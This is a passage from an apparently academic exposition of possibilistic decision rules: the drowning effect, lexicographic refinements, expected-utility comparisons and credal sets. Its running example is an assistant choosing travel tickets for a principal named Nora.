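The pessimistic rule often gives different options the same score, even after an agent has settled how to compare satisfaction across hypotheses and with plausibility. One extreme value in an option's row determines its score, so the comparison ignores the rest of the row. This is called the drowning effect. *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the minimum and maximum in the formulas. It can also hide information when answers conflict, and can make a useful question look worthless.

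### What the score leaves out

The tie between options C and D is the clearest case. D is better than C under h2 and never worse, yet both score 0.4, which is the level they share under the fully plausible h1.

Now suppose option B's level under h3 rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The plausibility of h3 is 0.2, so its floor is 0.8, and the adjusted value is 0.8 both before and after the change. B's score stays at 0.6. The difference between C and D was lost when the agent took the minimum, but this improvement is lost earlier, when the agent takes the maximum of the level and the floor.

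Suppose that, on the booking page, the coach company offers Nora's assistant a free transfer to an express coach. The transfer would raise the coach's level under the time hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.7, but that hypothesis has a floor of 0.8, so the coach scores 0.8 either way. The assistant therefore has no reason to choose the transfer, even though it is free and Nora might be in a hurry after all.

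Both cases violate Pareto efficiency, the principle that an option should rank above another if it is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one possible hypothesis. The optimistic rule violates it too. In an example from Ben Amor and colleagues, the owner of a start-up compares two plans. One guarantees a level of at least 0.5, while the other has a possibility of 0.2 of ending at 0.3. Both rules give both plans a score of 0.5.

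The survey *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* attributes the lack of discrimination to a coarse scale of values. Weng supports this by comparing the number of lotteries with the number of values a score can take. With six grades of plausibility and six outcomes, Weng's formula gives 31,031 lotteries, but a pessimistic score on that scale has six possible values. However, a finer scale would not separate C from D, because both scores would still equal their shared level under h1.

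Another test, in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees* by Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, measured how often ties matter. They generated 100 random problems for each length from two to seven successive decisions, and solved each problem with the plain rules and with refined rules that break ties. At most 82% of the plans that were optimal under a plain rule were also optimal under its refinement, and the share fell as the plans grew longer. Real bookings are not random trees, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Nora's assistant would go wrong, but it does show that ties for the best plan are common enough to need a policy.

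### Breaking ties with the optimistic score

The simplest repair keeps the pessimistic score and uses the optimistic score only to break ties. A, C and D all have a pessimistic score of 0.4, and their optimistic scores are 1, 0.4 and 0.6, so the ranking becomes B, A, D, C.

Godo and Zapico give axioms for this rule in *Lexicographic Combinations of Preference Relations in the Context of Possibilistic Decision Theory*. They keep the plain rule's ranking and independence axioms and replace the other two with three new ones, which rely on isolating each score. Mixing a lottery L with the best outcome b, both fully possible, raises its optimistic score to 1 and leaves its pessimistic score unchanged. Mixing L with the worst outcome w in the same way lowers its pessimistic score to 0 and leaves its optimistic score unchanged. The agent can therefore compare two lotteries by pessimistic score after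 mixing both with b, and by optimistic score after mixing both with w.

| Axiom | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Two attitudes | If L(x) ≤ M(x) for every x, then (1/L, 1/b) ≽ (1/M, 1/b) and (1/M, 1/w) ≽ (1/L, 1/w) |
| Continuity | For every L there are a unique λ and a unique μ such that (1/L, 1/b) ∼ (1/b, λ/w) and (1/L, 1/w) ∼ (μ/b, 1/w) |
| Priority | L ≽ M exactly when (1/L, 1/b) ≻ (1/M, 1/b), or these two tie and (1/L, 1/w) ≽ (1/M, 1/w) |

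The "two attitudes" axiom makes the agent averse to uncertainty when the best outcome is fully possible, and attracted to it when the worst outcome is fully possible. A ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when it compares lotteries first by a pessimistic score and then by an optimistic one. The two scores may assign different satisfaction levels to the same outcome, as long as they share a best and a worst outcome. Godo and Zapico add another axiom for agents that want both scores to use the same levels.

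They also prove that Giang and Shenoy's two-part utility amounts to a combination of this kind, provided that every outcome with a pessimistic score above 0 has a perfect optimistic score. Under that condition, it makes no difference which score comes first.

These axioms justify their rule less well than the plain rule's axioms do. The priority axiom restates the tie-breaking procedure, so an agent that doubts the procedure will doubt the axiom for the same reason. The repair also can't separate the start-up owner's two plans, which tie on both scores, and it ignores the improvement to B, because a hypothesis with plausibility 0.2 can't raise an optimistic score above 0.2.

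### Sorting the values

In a lexicographic refinement, the agent sorts each option's adjusted values from worst to best and compares two options by their worst values. If these are equal, it compares the next-worst values, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter. The worst value is the pessimistic score, so the refinement keeps every strict preference of the plain rule and only breaks ties.

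Sorted from worst to best, B's values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. B ranks first because the other three options each have a worst value of 0.4. C's second value is also 0.4, while A's and D's are 0.8, so C ranks last. A ranks above D because its third value is 1 and D's is 0.8. The ranking is again B, A, D, C.

This comparison still ignores the improvement to B, because the agent sorts the values after taking each maximum, which discards the smaller number. To detect the improvement, the agent has to keep both numbers. For each hypothesis h, it pairs the implausibility, 1 − π(h), with the satisfaction level, u(a, h). It compares two pairs by their larger numbers and, if those are equal, by their smaller ones. Then it sorts each option's pairs from worst to best and compares the sorted lists as before. In the table, the larger number in each pair comes first.

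| Option | Adjusted values, worst first | Pairs, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.8, 1 | (0.4, 0.2), (0.8, 0), (1, 0) |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | (0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.4) |
| B, improved under h3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | (0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.8) |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | (0.4, 0), (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0.4) |
| D | 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | (0.4, 0), (0.8, 0.4), (0.8, 0.4) |

The improved B now beats the original, because (0.8, 0.8) is better than (0.8, 0.4). The order of the rest is unchanged. Raising an option's level under one hypothesis improves that pair and leaves the others unchanged, so it always improves the sorted list. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that the refined ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies Pareto efficiency. They also prove that results that two options share never hide a difference between them, which restores the sure-thing principle. Even an impossible hypothesis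 contributes a pair, such as (1, 0.4), that could break a tie, so the agent should delete impossible hypotheses before sorting.

Pareto efficiency requires D to beat C and the improved B to beat the old one. It does not require A to beat D, which is better than A under both h2 and h3. When pairs are compared, A wins because the remaining value in its worst pair is 0.2, while D's is 0. That compares a satisfaction level under h2 with the implausibility of h1, so the agent relies on commensurability to break ties as well as to compute the main score. An assistant that considers its matching of the two scales only rough should give such a verdict little weight.

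### One pair for each hypothesis

The pairs have to stay attached to hypotheses. Ben Amor and colleagues also describe a version for one-step decisions in which the agent first turns each option into a lottery over satisfaction levels. This merges all hypotheses that give an option the same level into one entry.

For C, all three hypotheses merge into level 0.4 with possibility 1, which leaves the single pair (0.4, 0). D has the same pair plus (0.8, 0.4), because its level 0.8 has possibility 0.6. An absent pair counts as (1, 1), the best possible pair, so C ranks above D. The merged version therefore breaks the tie in favour of C, even though C is never better than D and is sometimes worse. Uncertainty aversion previously only ruled out a preference for D, but here it leads to a preference for C.

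Weng's refinement also works on lotteries. It replaces the two numbers of the two-part utility with sorted lists. Its four axioms are ranking, independence, continuity and a stipulated order on the lists, which can be pessimistic, optimistic or neutral. The pessimistic order ranks a certain middling result above a lottery in which a nearly best and a nearly worst result are both fully possible. The optimistic order ranks the lottery higher, and the neutral order leaves the two incomparable. If C and D are treated as lotteries with the pessimistic pairs from the earlier table, the pessimistic order again ranks C above D.

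Ben Amor and colleagues' own rule keeps a separate entry for every path through a decision tree instead of merging them. In a one-step choice for a principal, each hypothesis is one path, so an agent that uses this rule should compare rows of the table rather than lotteries.

### Back to expected utility

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, showed that a rule based on order can be Pareto efficient. They also showed that the repaired rules are special cases of expected utility, in which the probabilities and utilities are so widely spaced that a difference at one level outweighs everything at the levels below it.

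Ben Amor and colleagues state a sufficient spacing for decision trees. For a single decision with n hypotheses, it requires a function φ that turns grades into numbers such that

φ(α)² > n × φ(α′) whenever α > α′

With three hypotheses and six levels, the following numbers satisfy it.

| Grade α | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(α) | 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³¹ |

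Each hypothesis gets a probability proportional to φ of its plausibility, so h1, h2 and h3 have weights of 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹⁵. A satisfaction level u gets utility 1 − φ(1 − u), so its loss relative to a utility of 1 is φ(1 − u). Option A's expected loss is about 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴, almost entirely from h2, where its level is 0.2. B's is about 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from h1. C and D both lose 10⁻³ under h1, but C loses a further 10⁻⁶ under h2, where D loses 10⁻¹⁸. The ranking from smallest loss to largest is B, A, D, C, the same as with the pairs. The improvement to B lowers its loss by about 10⁻¹⁸.

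This weakens the claim that the pessimistic rule is a rival to expected utility. The refined ranking keeps every strict preference of the plain one, and it is also the ranking of a single expected-utility agent, so this agent agrees whenever the pessimistic rule strictly prefers one option to another. They differ only where the plain rule declares a tie and the agent doesn't, and the most obvious of those ties are defects that an agent would want to remove anyway.

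Fargier and Sabbadin say that their expected utilities remain qualitative because the agent can compute the ranking with only minimum, maximum and order reversal. That is a fair defence of the procedure. Any other numbers with enough spacing give the same ranking, so nobody has to ask Nora for particular numbers, and the agent need not believe them.

An assistant should not treat the probabilities and utilities in this representation as its actual estimates. The representation gives h2 a probability of about one in a thousand, while an assistant that calls a hypothesis fairly plausible may well put it at 0.3. The utilities are equally extreme. They are 0, 0.9, 0.999 and then so close to 1 that the last three levels are hard to tell apart, so nine tenths of the range lies between the worst level and the next. With more ordinary numbers, say probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the levels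 themselves as utilities, A has the higher expected utility, at 0.66 against 0.58 for B. An agent that maximises expected utility in Fargier and Sabbadin's sense is no closer to maximising the principal's expected utility.

The numbers are also awkward to compute with. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and would round away a gain of 10⁻¹⁸ in a utility close to 1. Longer plans need even wider gaps. For a tree with two decisions in a row, Ben Amor and colleagues use values that fall from 1 to 10⁻⁹¹ over six levels. When they solved their random problems with such numbers instead of sorted lists, fewer than 80% of the plans were optimal under the exact comparison. Sorting was slower but still took less than a second on their largest trees, which had 5,461 decision points, so there is little reason to use the numerical version.

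### Splitting a hypothesis

An expected-utility representation makes confidence additive again, so the choice again depends on how the agent groups the hypotheses. Suppose price and time are both fully plausible. Ticket X has level 1 if price decides and 0.4 if time does, and ticket Y has the reverse, so they tie. The assistant then notices that Nora could be in a hurry for two reasons, to reach her meeting or to get home afterwards, and lists these as separate, fully plausible hypotheses with the same levels as before. X's sorted values are now 0.4, 0.4, 1 and Y's are 0.4, 1, 1, so Y wins even though the assistant has learned nothing about Nora.

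The plain rule is immune to this, because repeating a number changes neither a minimum nor a maximum. The table compares the rules on this immunity and on their power to separate options. Its last column counts the ranks each rule can distinguish among the 216 possible rows, given six satisfaction levels and the three hypotheses with plausibilities 1, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Rule | Ranks D above C | Rewards the improvement to B | Splitting can change the ranking | Ranks among 216 rows |
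|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic score | No | No | No | 6 |
| Pessimistic, then optimistic score | Yes | No | No | 17 |
| Sorted adjusted values | Yes | No | Yes | 30 |
| Sorted pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | 215 |

Sorting the pairs leaves only two of the 216 rows tied, but much of that precision comes from counting hypotheses that the assistant may have separated or lumped together for convenience. Where the list has no natural division, a more modest repair is safer. The agent takes the options with the highest pessimistic score and discards any option if another of them does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. This removes C in favour of D and the ordinary coach in favour of the express, and splitting a hypothesis does not change the result. If B were unavailable, both A and D would remain, and the agent would have to admit that it lacks the information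 to choose between them.

### Adding a hypothesis

Adding a new hypothesis can affect the decision more than splitting an existing one. Suppose the assistant realises that Nora may not want to go to Brussels at all, and so would hate every ticket. If this hypothesis is fully plausible, every option has an adjusted value of 0 under it, so every pessimistic score falls to 0 and all the options tie. The assistant loses all its earlier reasons for preferring one ticket to another, even though the new hypothesis doesn't favour any of them.

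Here the lexicographic repairs work well. With options A to D, each sorted list gains the same worst entry, so the agent compares the next one, and the ranking is still B, A, D, C. Breaking ties with the optimistic score does worse. The pessimistic scores are now all tied, so the optimistic scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 decide, and A comes first. Adding a hypothesis under which all the options are equally bad has made a previously cautious agent pick the boldest one.

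Suppose instead that the new hypothesis gives B level 0 and the other three level 1. B's adjusted value under that hypothesis is 1 minus the hypothesis's plausibility. B still ranks first while that plausibility is below 0.6. At 0.6 it ties with the others under the plain rule and falls behind A and D when the agent sorts. Above 0.6 it comes last under every version, and the agent that sorts books A, which the principal would dislike if h2 were true. No refinement can prevent this, because a refinement must keep the plain rule's strict preferences.

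This lets anyone who can add to the list veto any option by imagining a person who would hate it. The principle of least commitment makes this easier, because a new hypothesis has no evidence against it yet and so starts at grade 1. The assistant can protect itself by also grading a general statement, such as that Nora's tastes are among those she has shown on earlier trips. If it holds this statement with certainty 0.5, every newly invented hypothesis is capped at 0.5 and B keeps first place. A complaint about B can then change the booking only if something Nora has said or done supports it.

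## Expected utility compared with possibilistic rules

Like the pessimistic rule, expected utility depends on how the agent lists the hypotheses. A new hypothesis can change a pessimistic choice only if the chosen option does badly under it. But under expected utility, the probability assigned to a new hypothesis must come from the others, so adding one can change the probability of claims that have little to do with it. Critics take this as evidence that a single probability distribution cannot represent ignorance.

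### The argument from ignorance

The argument starts from Destercke's premise that ignorance should not produce knowledge. If the assistant has no information about Nora, it should accept only what follows from its list, such as that price, climate or time determines her choice, and should not conclude that she probably prefers the train.

To use a probability distribution, however, the assistant must give each hypothesis a probability, and it has no reason to make one higher than another. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) traces the usual solution to Jakob Bernoulli and to John Maynard Keynes, who named it the principle of indifference. If exactly one of k hypotheses is true and nothing favours any of them, each gets probability 1/k.

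As noted earlier, equal shares make it two-thirds probable that Nora prefers the train to the plane. They also make "price or climate decides" twice as probable as "time decides". In *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief*, Snow (2013) objects that any single distribution ranks every pair of claims in this way. Snow holds that someone without evidence should rank one claim above another only if the second logically implies the first.

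The probability of an implication also depends on how the hypotheses are listed. If the assistant splits the time hypothesis in two, as in the earlier example, each of the four hypotheses gets a probability of one quarter. The probability that she prefers the train to the plane then falls from two thirds to one half, although the assistant has learned nothing.

In Destercke's example, a numerical weight measures how much a traveller cares about one of two criteria. The analyst considers six candidate values: 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. Three of them exceed 0.55, so the probability that the weight exceeds 0.55 is 0.5. Adding 0.5 as a seventh candidate lowers this probability to 3/7 (which Destercke truncates to 0.42), so the weight is now more likely to be below 0.55 than above it.

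A possibility distribution doesn't have this problem. Under total ignorance, the claim keeps possibility 1 and necessity 0 whether there are six candidates or seven.

### Bayesian replies

Bayesians represent all uncertainty by probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. One of their replies is that the critics misuse the principle of indifference, which applies only to a proper list of alternatives. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the example of a book of unknown colour. Someone who gives red probability 1/2 because the book is either red or not red could do the same for black and for blue, and the three probabilities would add up to more than 1.

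Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, use a horse race to examine whether equal probabilities can represent ignorance. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the race gives probability 1/2 to "horse 4 wins" and also to "an even-numbered horse wins". This leaves no probability for any other even-numbered horse. A Bayesian would first find out how many horses are running and then divide the probability equally among them. Dubois and Prade accept this method for dice, which have a known number of faces, but experts often cannot list all the alternatives in advance. They could add "all other possibilities" to the list, but giving that entry an equal share would be hard to justify. Preference hypotheses resemble the expert's alternatives, since nobody can say how many there are.

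For a numerical weight, a Bayesian can avoid the list by spreading the probability evenly over the whole interval from 0 to 1. The probability that the weight exceeds 0.55 is then 0.45, however many candidates the analyst writes down. But an even spread over one quantity may be uneven over another that carries the same information. Suppose Nora would pay between 10 and 40 euros to save an hour. If the assistant spreads the probability evenly over euros per hour, the chance that she would pay more than 20 is two thirds. If it spreads the probability evenly over the equivalent range of 1.5 to 6 minutes per euro, the chance is one third. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) reports the philosopher John Norton's argument that a uniform distribution fails the invariance requirements that a representation of ignorance should meet.

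A better reply is that the assistant doesn't have to start again whenever it changes the list. If it splits the time hypothesis, it can divide that hypothesis's probability of one third into two sixths and leave the other probabilities unchanged. The probability that Nora prefers the train to the plane is then still two thirds. This keeps the assistant consistent over time, but an assistant that had begun with four hypotheses would have started with a probability of one half. Bayesians can accept that, because they don't have to claim that the starting probabilities are neutral. The assistant has usually met other travellers, and what it knows about them is a better starting point than equal probabilities.

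Dubois and Prade also object that a single probability doesn't distinguish ignorance from known randomness. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and someone who has seen it land heads in half of a million tosses both give heads probability 1/2, but only the first can hope to learn much from another toss. A Bayesian can represent this difference by assigning probabilities to the coin's possible biases. If all biases are equally probable, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads on the next from 1/2 to 2/3, while the probability hardly changes for the coin with a million recorded tosses. Destercke lists hierarchical models like this one as repairs, and it does separate ignorance from randomness. But the assistant still has to choose the distribution over biases, so the dispute about neutral starting points applies to that choice too.

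The physicist Richard Cox offered a more general defence of probability, a theorem that his supporters read as proof that any reasonable measure of belief must be a probability. Cox assumed that the degree of belief in a claim determines the degree of belief in its denial. Dubois and Prade reply that this assumption excludes possibility theory. If a claim has possibility 1, its denial may have any possibility from 0 to 1, so an agent needs two numbers to describe its belief in the claim. Cox's theorem can't settle whether one number is enough, because it assumes that one is.

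The argument from ignorance shows that equal probabilities are not a neutral way to represent ignorance, but not that an agent should avoid probabilities when it has to act. Dubois and Prade themselves distinguish representing knowledge from making a decision, and accept that the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends equal probabilities under ignorance, may be useful for making decisions. The pessimistic rule also produces a decision under ignorance, since it then reduces to maximin, which favors booking the train.

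### The four options with probabilities

Expected utility and possibilistic rules can select different options from A to D. Suppose h1, h2 and h3 have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the satisfaction levels are utilities. Option A's expected utility is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.75, and option B's is 0.59. An agent maximizing expected utility therefore chooses A, while the pessimistic rule selects B.

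Relabeling level 0.6 as 0.9 and level 0.8 as 0.95 keeps all the levels in order. To relabel plausibility together with satisfaction, the agent must also raise the floor for h3 from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers h3's plausibility to 0.05. The floor for h2 stays at 0.4.

| Option | Expected utility | Expected utility, relabelled | Pessimistic score | Pessimistic score, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
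| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.875 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The relabelling makes B the best option by expected utility but doesn't change the pessimistic ranking. A Bayesian would say that the two sets of numbers describe principals with different tastes, and that the agent should find out which one it is acting for. If the other levels keep their values, B has the higher expected utility when level 0.6 has a utility above about 0.77. The agent can ask the principal whether she would prefer a certain result at level 0.6 or a gamble with a 77% chance of the best result and a 23% chance of the worst. If she prefers the certain result, the agent should choose B. If the agent can't ask, it has to guess her answer, and its choice depends on that guess.

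The probabilities matter less in this example. With the original levels, A is better than B by 0.4 under h1 and worse by 0.4 under each of the other two. A therefore has the higher expected utility exactly when the probability of h1 is above 0.5. An agent that is unsure whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.8 can still choose A with confidence.

Other decisions are more fragile. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes a coin whose probability of heads is known only to lie between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent can choose among six gambles, three of which are shown here.

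| Gamble | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Has the highest expected utility when the probability of heads is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Above 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Below 2/5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Between 2/5 and 2/3 |

Both switching points lie inside the known range, so if an agent picks a probability from the range arbitrarily, that pick may determine which gamble it chooses. Troffaes concludes that expected utility does not adequately represent the best choice when the probability is arbitrary. Before relying on expected utility, the agent can at least calculate the probabilities at which its choice would change and check whether its information rules them out.

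### Dominance and exploitation

If every hypothesis has positive probability, an agent that maximises expected utility always prefers an option that is better than another under at least one hypothesis and worse under none. With the original levels, D's expected utility is 0.10 higher than C's, but the pessimistic rule ranks them equally.

Others can exploit the pessimistic tie. If the agent holds D and a seller offers C in exchange, the agent is indifferent and may accept, so the principal loses the better result under h2 without compensation. An expected-utility agent would demand compensation worth at least 0.10. The pessimistic agent does avoid the cycles of exchange that the lifting rule can produce, which leave an agent worse off, because its ranking is complete and transitive.

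In the best-known exploitation argument for probability, Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as the price at which someone would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if a claim is true. If someone's prices don't follow the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that this person is certain to lose money. If the agent used the plausibilities of h1, h2 and h3 as prices, it would pay 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 for the three bets. Exactly one of them would pay 1, so the agent would lose 0.8 whichever hypothesis is true.

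The agent can avoid this by setting separate buying and selling prices. It pays at most a claim's necessity for a bet on that claim, and sells the bet for at least the claim's possibility. As Troffaes explains, such prices lead to a sure loss only if no probability distribution satisfies all of them. As long as one hypothesis has plausibility 1, some distribution satisfies them all.

The gap between the two prices makes the agent miss some good offers. Suppose a seller offers a bet on h1 for 0.45, and later a bet against h1 at the same price. The necessity of h1 is 0.4 and that of its denial is 0, so an agent that considers each offer separately refuses both. Together the bets would have cost 0.90 and paid 1 for certain. A Bayesian would take at least one of them, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so they cannot both be below 0.45.

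Martin, Prim and Williams (2021), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, use the exploitation argument against Bayesians. In their example, an agent takes on an uncertain loss in return for a payment. The Bayesian accepts any payment above the expected loss, while an agent that treats possibilities as upper bounds on probabilities demands the highest expected loss those bounds allow. In 5,000 simulated sets of 15 trials with a true success rate of 0.6, a Bayesian who started with equal probability for every success rate lost an average of 0.0025 per transaction, while the other agent gained 0.0069.

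This comparison favours the agent that charges more, because both agents face the same losses and the comparison leaves out the business that a higher price would drive away. A Bayesian can also point out that the agent loses on average at a success rate of 0.6, but that its expected gain is zero over all the rates considered equally probable at the start. Still, the simulation shows that fair prices can lose money steadily when the starting probabilities don't match the facts. The possibility measure of Martin and colleagues has the advantage of guaranteeing that a true hypothesis gets a possibility of α or less in at most a fraction α of data sets. Nora's assistant has no such guarantee for grades based on its own impressions.

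The betting prices and the simulation do not directly concern the pessimistic rule as stated earlier, because an agent that knows only the order of its grades cannot set prices. This protects the agent from de Finetti's opponent, but it also prevents the agent from telling whether an upgrade is worth its fee, unless it ranks "the upgrade with the fee" as another option.

### One choice or many

Dubois and colleagues, like Zapico, link expected utility to repeated decisions, and they designed their possibilistic framework for choices an agent makes only once.

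Suppose an agent acts for a thousand principals, and h1 is true of 700 of them, h2 of 250 and h3 of 50. Average satisfaction is 0.75 if the agent chooses A for everyone and 0.59 if it chooses B, so following the pessimistic rule, which chooses B, lowers average satisfaction by 0.16. Fargier and Sabbadin's expected-utility version of a refined pessimistic rule would lower it by the same amount, because its widely spaced probabilities are not the actual frequencies.

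The averages don't show how A's results are distributed. A gives 700 principals the best result, but 250 get only 0.2 and 50 get 0, while B gives everyone at least 0.4. Whether some people's gains make up for others' losses is a separate question from uncertainty about one person. If all the bookings are for Nora, and her wishes vary from trip to trip in the same proportions, that question doesn't arise and the case for A is stronger.

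A gains 0.4 over B when h1 is true and loses 0.4 otherwise, so its total over several trips is higher if h1 is true on more than half of them. If the trips are independent, the probability that A has the higher total is 70% for one trip, 90% for nine and 98% for 25. Repetition makes A's advantage more reliable, but A is already more likely to do better on the first trip. An agent that chooses B for a single trip needs a reason to give the possible loss more weight than the likely gain.

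Not every one-time choice is as exceptional as a honeymoon, which also weakens the case for possibilistic rules. Nora makes hundreds of one-time choices over her life, and their results can partly compensate for each other. If her assistant uses the pessimistic rule for all of them, it repeatedly gives up expected gains. Whether good results elsewhere could make up for a bad one, as they could for a dull dinner, matters more than whether the choice happens only once.

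Averaging also requires the agent's errors to be independent. An agent that misjudges what all its principals want will make the same mistake a thousand times. If h1 is true of only 300 of them, choosing A gives a lower average than B, and further bookings don't help unless the agent notices its error. An agent that serves many people using one model of their preferences has more decisions to average over than a personal assistant, but an error in that model also does more harm.

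### Possibilities as bounds on probabilities

An agent can treat the necessity of each claim as the lowest probability the claim might have, and the possibility as the highest, instead of choosing between one exact distribution and an ordinal ranking. Many distributions usually fit these bounds, and statisticians call the set of them a credal set. With plausibilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for h1, h2 and h3, h1 must have a probability of at least 0.4, h3 at most 0.2, and h2 and h3 together at most 0.6. The distribution 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 satisfies these conditions, as do infinitely many others.

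Each distribution gives an option its own expected utility. The smallest of these is the option's lower expectation, and the largest is its upper expectation. Martin and colleagues show that the agent need not search through the credal set for the upper expectation, because a formula called the Choquet integral gives it directly, and a matching formula gives the lower one. In Destercke's notation, the lower expectation of an option a is

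E(a) = the integral, as α runs from 0 to 1, of the smallest u(a, h) among hypotheses with π(h) ≥ α

For each plausibility level α, the agent finds an option's worst case among the hypotheses with plausibility of at least α, then averages these worst cases over all levels. The table shows this calculation for the four options.

| Levels of plausibility | Share of the scale | Hypotheses that reach them | Worst case of A | B | C | D |
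|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | h1, h2, h3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | h1, h2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | h1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

B ranks first, as it does under the pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule ties A, C and D, but A now ranks above the other two because its excellent result under h1 counts towards the average. C and D still tie because the credal set includes the distribution in which h1 is certain, and D is no better than C under h1. Troffaes removes dominated options such as C before applying any criterion, so such ties don't matter.

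The Γ-maximin rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. The upper expectations are 1 for A, 0.64 for D, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C, so an optimist would choose A. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations. Under this criterion, A beats B unless the lower expectation has a weight above five sixths, so only a very cautious agent would choose B.

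Troffaes also considers E-admissibility, under which an agent keeps every option that has the highest expected utility for at least one distribution in the credal set. A qualifies if h1 has probability 0.7, D if h1 and h2 have 0.4 and 0.6, and B if the three probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The agent therefore keeps all three and must choose among them some other way. As it learns more and the credal set shrinks, the list can only get shorter. Γ-maximin usually returns a single option even under complete ignorance, where it coincides with maximin, so its output doesn't show how much the agent knows. Minimax regret, also used in preference learning, picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best alternative is smallest.

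Γ-maximin can also select an option that doesn't maximize expected utility under any distribution. In Troffaes's coin example, another gamble pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. It has the highest lower expectation of the six, but for every probability of heads some other gamble has a higher expected utility. Choosing gamble 2 with probability 20% and gamble 3 with probability 80% is also better, with an expected payoff of 2.4 in either case. A cautious agent can answer that it would still end up with one of those two gambles and might receive nothing. That answer is consistent, but the agent can then no longer treat payoffs as utilities, which already include the person's attitude to risk. Teddy Seidenfeld also objects that Γ-maximin works badly for sequences of decisions.

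The lower expectation also needs cardinal numbers, for plausibility as well as for satisfaction. If the plausibilities of h2 and h3 were 0.3 and 0.05 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, their order would be the same, but the lower expectations of A and B would be 0.75 and 0.59, and A would rank higher. An agent that has only a rough order of plausibility can't use the lower expectation without inventing the precise information that the pessimistic rule was meant to avoid. The approach suits an agent that can't defend exact probabilities but can defend some bounds, for instance that the probability of h3 is at most one in five.

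Credal sets also make it hard for an agent to learn when it starts from total ignorance. The set then contains every distribution, including some that give almost all the probability to any given hypothesis. Snow calls this invincible ignorance. If the agent revises each distribution by Bayes's rule, the set still contains extreme distributions favouring each hypothesis, and they will not agree unless the evidence rules hypotheses out. Snow considers giving every hypothesis a small minimum probability, but with 100 hypotheses the evidence would have to favour one of them by at least 99 to 1 before the agent considered it at least as likely as its denial. Possibility theory avoids this by not using Bayes's rule here. A single statement such as "time does not decide" can overcome the agent's ignorance, but only because the agent itself supplies the degree of certainty.

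### What possibility theory cannot express

Some ordinary information about a principal does not fit into a possibility distribution. Destercke's example is a comparison of two probabilities, such as "price is at least as likely as time to be the deciding factor". This limits the probability of time to 0.5, since otherwise price would be less likely, but sets no upper limit on price or climate. The closest possibility distribution therefore has grade 1 for price, 1 for climate and 0.5 for time. But these bounds also allow probabilities of 0.1 for price, 0.4 for climate and 0.5 for time, which would make price less likely than time. An agent can use the order of the grades to record that price is at least as plausible as time, but this has different consequences from comparing probabilities. If price is at least as plausible as climate and as time, it is also at least as plausible as "climate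 or time", an inference that doesn't hold for probabilities.

Possibility theory can't represent an exact probability such as one half either. Suppose Nora was in a hurry on 25 of her last 50 recorded trips, so the assistant gives "time decides" a probability of one half. In possibility theory, the assistant can state that the probability is at least one half or that it is at most one half, but not both.

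If the agent converts the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into the tightest possibility distribution that allows them, the grades are 1, 0.30 and 0.05. Each grade is the combined probability of that hypothesis and all the less probable ones. The lower expectations of A and B equal their expected utilities, 0.75 and 0.59, because neither option does better under a less probable hypothesis than under a more probable one. D does best under h2, and its lower expectation is 0.40, compared with an expected utility of 0.50. The conversion therefore penalises options that are good mainly under the less likely hypotheses.

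Statements can also conflict in possibility theory when the corresponding probability bounds are compatible. Suppose one friend says that Nora chooses by price and another says that she chooses by time, and the assistant gives each statement certainty 0.3. Combining them by the minimum leaves all three hypotheses at possibility 0.7, which is a degree of inconsistency of 0.3. If the statements are instead read as probability bounds, price and time each need a probability of at least 0.3, so giving each one half satisfies both. Destercke notes that possibility theory's idea of inconsistency comes from logic and is therefore stricter than the probabilistic one. The stricter idea is useful if the friends are describing one fixed preference, since at least one of them must be wrong, but misleading if Nora's priorities vary from trip to trip and both friends have seen part of the pattern.

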